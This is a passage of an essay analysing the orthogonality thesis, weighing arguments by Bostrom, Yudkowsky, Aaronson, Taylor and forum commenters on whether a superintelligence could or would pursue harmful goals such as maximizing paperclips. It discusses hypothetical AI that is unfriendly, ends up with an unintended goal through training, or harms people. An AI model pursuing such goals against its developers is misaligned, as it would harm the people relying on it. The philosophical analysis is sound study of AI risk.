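A critic on the forum LessWrong accused Bostrom of committing a "possibility-therefore-probability fallacy" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The critic argued that Bostrom would otherwise have had little reason to mention such a weak thesis.

A defender responded by quoting the book, where Bostrom writes that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence and scientific curiosity. He adds that it is "no less possible", and "technically a lot easier", to build one that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. He concludes that the first superintelligence may have such a goal unless people make a special effort.

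In this passage, Bostrom relies on a separate premise about what is easier to build, so he does not infer probability from possibility alone. The premise is open to doubt, and the defender rejected it too. Today's developers start with models that have learned from human writing, and it is much easier to get humanlike conversation from such a model than a single-minded interest in pi. The premise also shows that Bostrom does not think all goals are equally likely. The defender still thought Bostrom should have warned readers about the fallacy and was partly to blame for misunderstandings.

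A similar dispute arose in the comments on *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*. One commenter quoted an argument that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan. It has three premises: the orthogonality thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, and the possibility of very rapid gains in capability. Yudkowsky concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem because AI is "not automatically nice" and "by default does things we regard as harmful". The commenter objected that this shows only that AI might be unfriendly. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence introduces "further reasons" to think the problem is hard, which the first commenter had not seen.

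"Not automatically" requires only a possibility, but "by default" is about what to expect. Another commenter took the thesis to mean that a random AI would probably be unfriendly. That depends on what "random" means, and the thesis is equally true whether a friendly AI is likely or unlikely. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and only one is friendly. If all are equally likely, the chance of a friendly AI is 0.1%. If training makes the friendly goal 9,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is about 90%.

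### Aaronson and Taylor

Some critics accept that a superintelligence could have a goal like making paperclips, and dispute only that we should expect this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis and accepts at most what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He thinks there could be a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips, just as there are brilliant people who care mostly about heroin, but that it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He writes of an AI that masters moral philosophy but never uses it to question its goal, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial."

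Aaronson's evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that the best scientists and philosophers mostly opposed the Nazis. He thinks anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis must stop believing that education improves people morally. That doesn't follow, because education might improve people by extending the sympathy they already have for others, and do nothing for a machine that starts with none. His examples are better evidence about humans, and perhaps about machines that learn from humans, than about intelligence in general.

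In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor looks for a position between two extremes. One, which she calls diagonality, is that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The other is Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that an agent pursuing a goal needs no complication beyond what the goal itself requires. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but does not lead all agents to the same ones.

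One of Taylor's reasons is that agents define their goals in terms of what they think exists, and they revise those ideas as they learn. A phlogiston maximizer that learns from modern chemistry that phlogiston doesn't exist has to change its goal or give up. Paperclips do exist, but Taylor thinks the concept is most natural at around the human level of intelligence. She also knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new understanding of the world.

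Another of her arguments is that an agent's choices do not show which part of them comes from its beliefs and which from its values. For example, one man thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. He loses 1 point if he carries an umbrella, whatever the weather, and 4 if he gets wet. His expected loss is 1 with the umbrella and 2 without it, so he takes it. A second man thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. His expected losses are 2/3 and 4/3, so he makes the same choice. In general, an agent's choices stay the same if the relative likelihood it gives a circumstance is multiplied by any factor and its concern for what happens in that circumstance is divided by the same factor. Taylor argues that because intelligence constrains beliefs, and a difference in beliefs can be redescribed as a difference in values, intelligence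 probably constrains values too.

Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of her others, and it does not rule out a paperclip maximizer. A machine's program can store its probabilities and goals separately even if nobody could distinguish them by watching what it does. Taylor told a commenter that entities like paperclip maximizers seem "possible / coherent", and gave this as a reason to reject diagonality. Her view therefore conflicts mostly with the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, not with the claim that such agents are possible.

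Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, while a commenter guesses 60. In statistics, the correlation between two quantities is the cosine of an angle, so taken literally these guesses would mean correlations of about 0.999 and 0.5. But a correlation requires a scale, and goals have no natural order from low to high. She admits that it is unclear what question her guess answers.

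### What one counterexample refutes

Many defenders say that the thesis was never a forecast. Yudkowsky contrasts it with "inevitabilist" claims, such as that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. One possible exception is enough to refute a claim about what must happen:

> Claim: □ (every superintelligence is benevolent)
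>
> Counterexample: ◇ (some superintelligence is not benevolent)

The claim that a ruthless superintelligence is possible contradicts the claim that superintelligence is necessarily benevolent only if the two claims are about the same range of possible worlds. If a ruthless AIXI exists in some possible world with different laws of nature, then superintelligence is not benevolent in every possible world. Our laws of nature could still guarantee benevolence, just as relativity could still be true here if particles outran light in that world.

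The reading that defenders need depends on their opponent. If Gewirth's principle is supposed to bind every agent as a matter of logic, a metaphysically possible exception is enough to refute it. Yudkowsky's inevitabilists talk about AIs that people build, so a counterexample to their view has to be at least nomologically possible. Armstrong also cites Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that any AI satisfying certain mild constraints would tend towards particular moralities. Even an actual paperclip maximizer might not refute that, because it might not satisfy the constraints or might be an exception to the tendency.

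Yudkowsky says the thesis matters because it supports two practical claims, that people could build a nice AI and that they could fail without the AI deciding to be nice anyway. Both claims are about what people can do, so they require practical feasibility, which the nomological reading does not establish.

It is also unclear how many people this reply is aimed at. Yudkowsky says he knows of nobody familiar with the advanced arguments who thinks sufficiently capable AIs would automatically adopt human-friendly goals. The reply is probably more useful for people outside that group, since Myers and Everett found that they expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral.

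### Who has to prove what

Defenders often say that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that intelligence restricts goals. In his reply to Geraschenko, Yudkowsky appealed again to the enormous number of possible minds. That is a reason to lean initially towards thinking that a particular pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. But the thesis covers nearly every goal, so its defenders also bear a substantial burden of proof.

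In an older exchange on LessWrong, a defender said that critics must believe it is "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses by any criterion except one. Another participant replied that this sounds less strange if every practical route to superintelligence restricts its goals, as artificial evolution or copying the brains of very clever people might. That is a good answer if the question is what people could build, but it doesn't meet the challenge on the nomological reading, which requires no practical route.

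The burden of proof shifts again when the subject is probability. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason. One such reason is that developers are aiming at it. Byrnes, who is pessimistic about AI, thinks programmers are unlikely to end up with a uniformly random goal. Developers may still miss the target, but the lack of a proof that intelligent machines must be kind is not evidence that developers will miss. Showing that they probably will requires evidence about their methods.

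### Separate arguments for probability

Byrnes defends the thesis by agreeing that it makes only the modest claim, and that the case for danger needs further arguments. He mentions Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what you want once you optimize for it, and the worry that training may give a system a different goal from the one intended. He doubts that many people treat the thesis as sufficient by itself. The post's author replied that the concern was less about experts than about people choosing careers and causes to fund.

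Critics still see the thesis as central. In a 2025 blog post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson calls the thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of their case. In *counting arguments and ai*, the blogger segyges traces the book's central claim to interpretations of the thesis, but calls the thesis in its basic form "basically inoffensive".

A premise can be crucial to an argument and still do little to raise the probability of its conclusion. If you are 95% confident in the nomological reading, and think there is a 10% chance of disaster if it is true and none if it is false, your overall probability of disaster is 9.5%. Becoming certain of that reading would raise it only to 10%. Any further increase has to come from the other arguments, which enter at the later steps of this table.

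| Step | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From coherence to metaphysical possibility | A reliable link between what reasoning cannot rule out and what could have existed, or a witness | Understanding moral truths necessarily makes an agent care about them |
| From metaphysical to nomological possibility | A design that works with finite resources and breaks no law of nature | Every design with that goal needs impossible amounts of computation |
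| From nomological possibility to practical feasibility | A method within people's reach that produces the agent | No available training method leads to that goal |
| From practical feasibility to likelihood | Evidence about what developers will try, what they will get and whether the goal will last | Developers aim at something else and usually succeed |

Armstrong seems to accept that his argument leaves the last step open. He says the relevance of the thesis for AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

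### Critics' errors in the other direction

Critics sometimes treat a failure at a late step as if it undid the earlier ones. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually a tiny disturbance will knock it over, and it will not right itself. Even if selection works against paperclip maximizers in this way, they are still possible, just as a balanced pencil is. The analogy supports a prediction about which goals will last, which is much weaker than the title's claim that selection defeats the thesis.

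Another mistake is to treat a small exception as a refutation. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* (2026) declares the thesis "stone-dead" because some goals do not fit into a very simple model of the world. Bostrom had already made an exception for minds too limited to hold a complicated goal. The objection would matter if it covered a large class of goals at high levels of intelligence, but a superintelligence could easily represent a paperclip.

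A subtler mistake is to conclude that paperclip maximizers are impossible because an argument for their possibility has failed. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, but the theorem was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Similarly, someone who stops trusting conceivability should withdraw only the support it gave. In the earlier illustration, that would lower confidence in the agent's possibility from 68% back to 50%. Only a positive reason to think the agent impossible should lower it further.

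The thesis may imply little about probability, but that doesn't show that AI is safe either. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* lists nine ways intelligence and good goals might go together, without taking a position on how likely they are. In one, friendly AI is about as easy to build as any other kind, and most developers want it. Paperclip maximizers would then be rare even if the thesis were true on all three readings. In another, a machine cannot model social behaviour without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. If that were a strict law, it would threaten the nomological reading for any superintelligence that understands people. If machines without that sense were only harder to build, the thesis would survive, and the danger would depend on how much harder.
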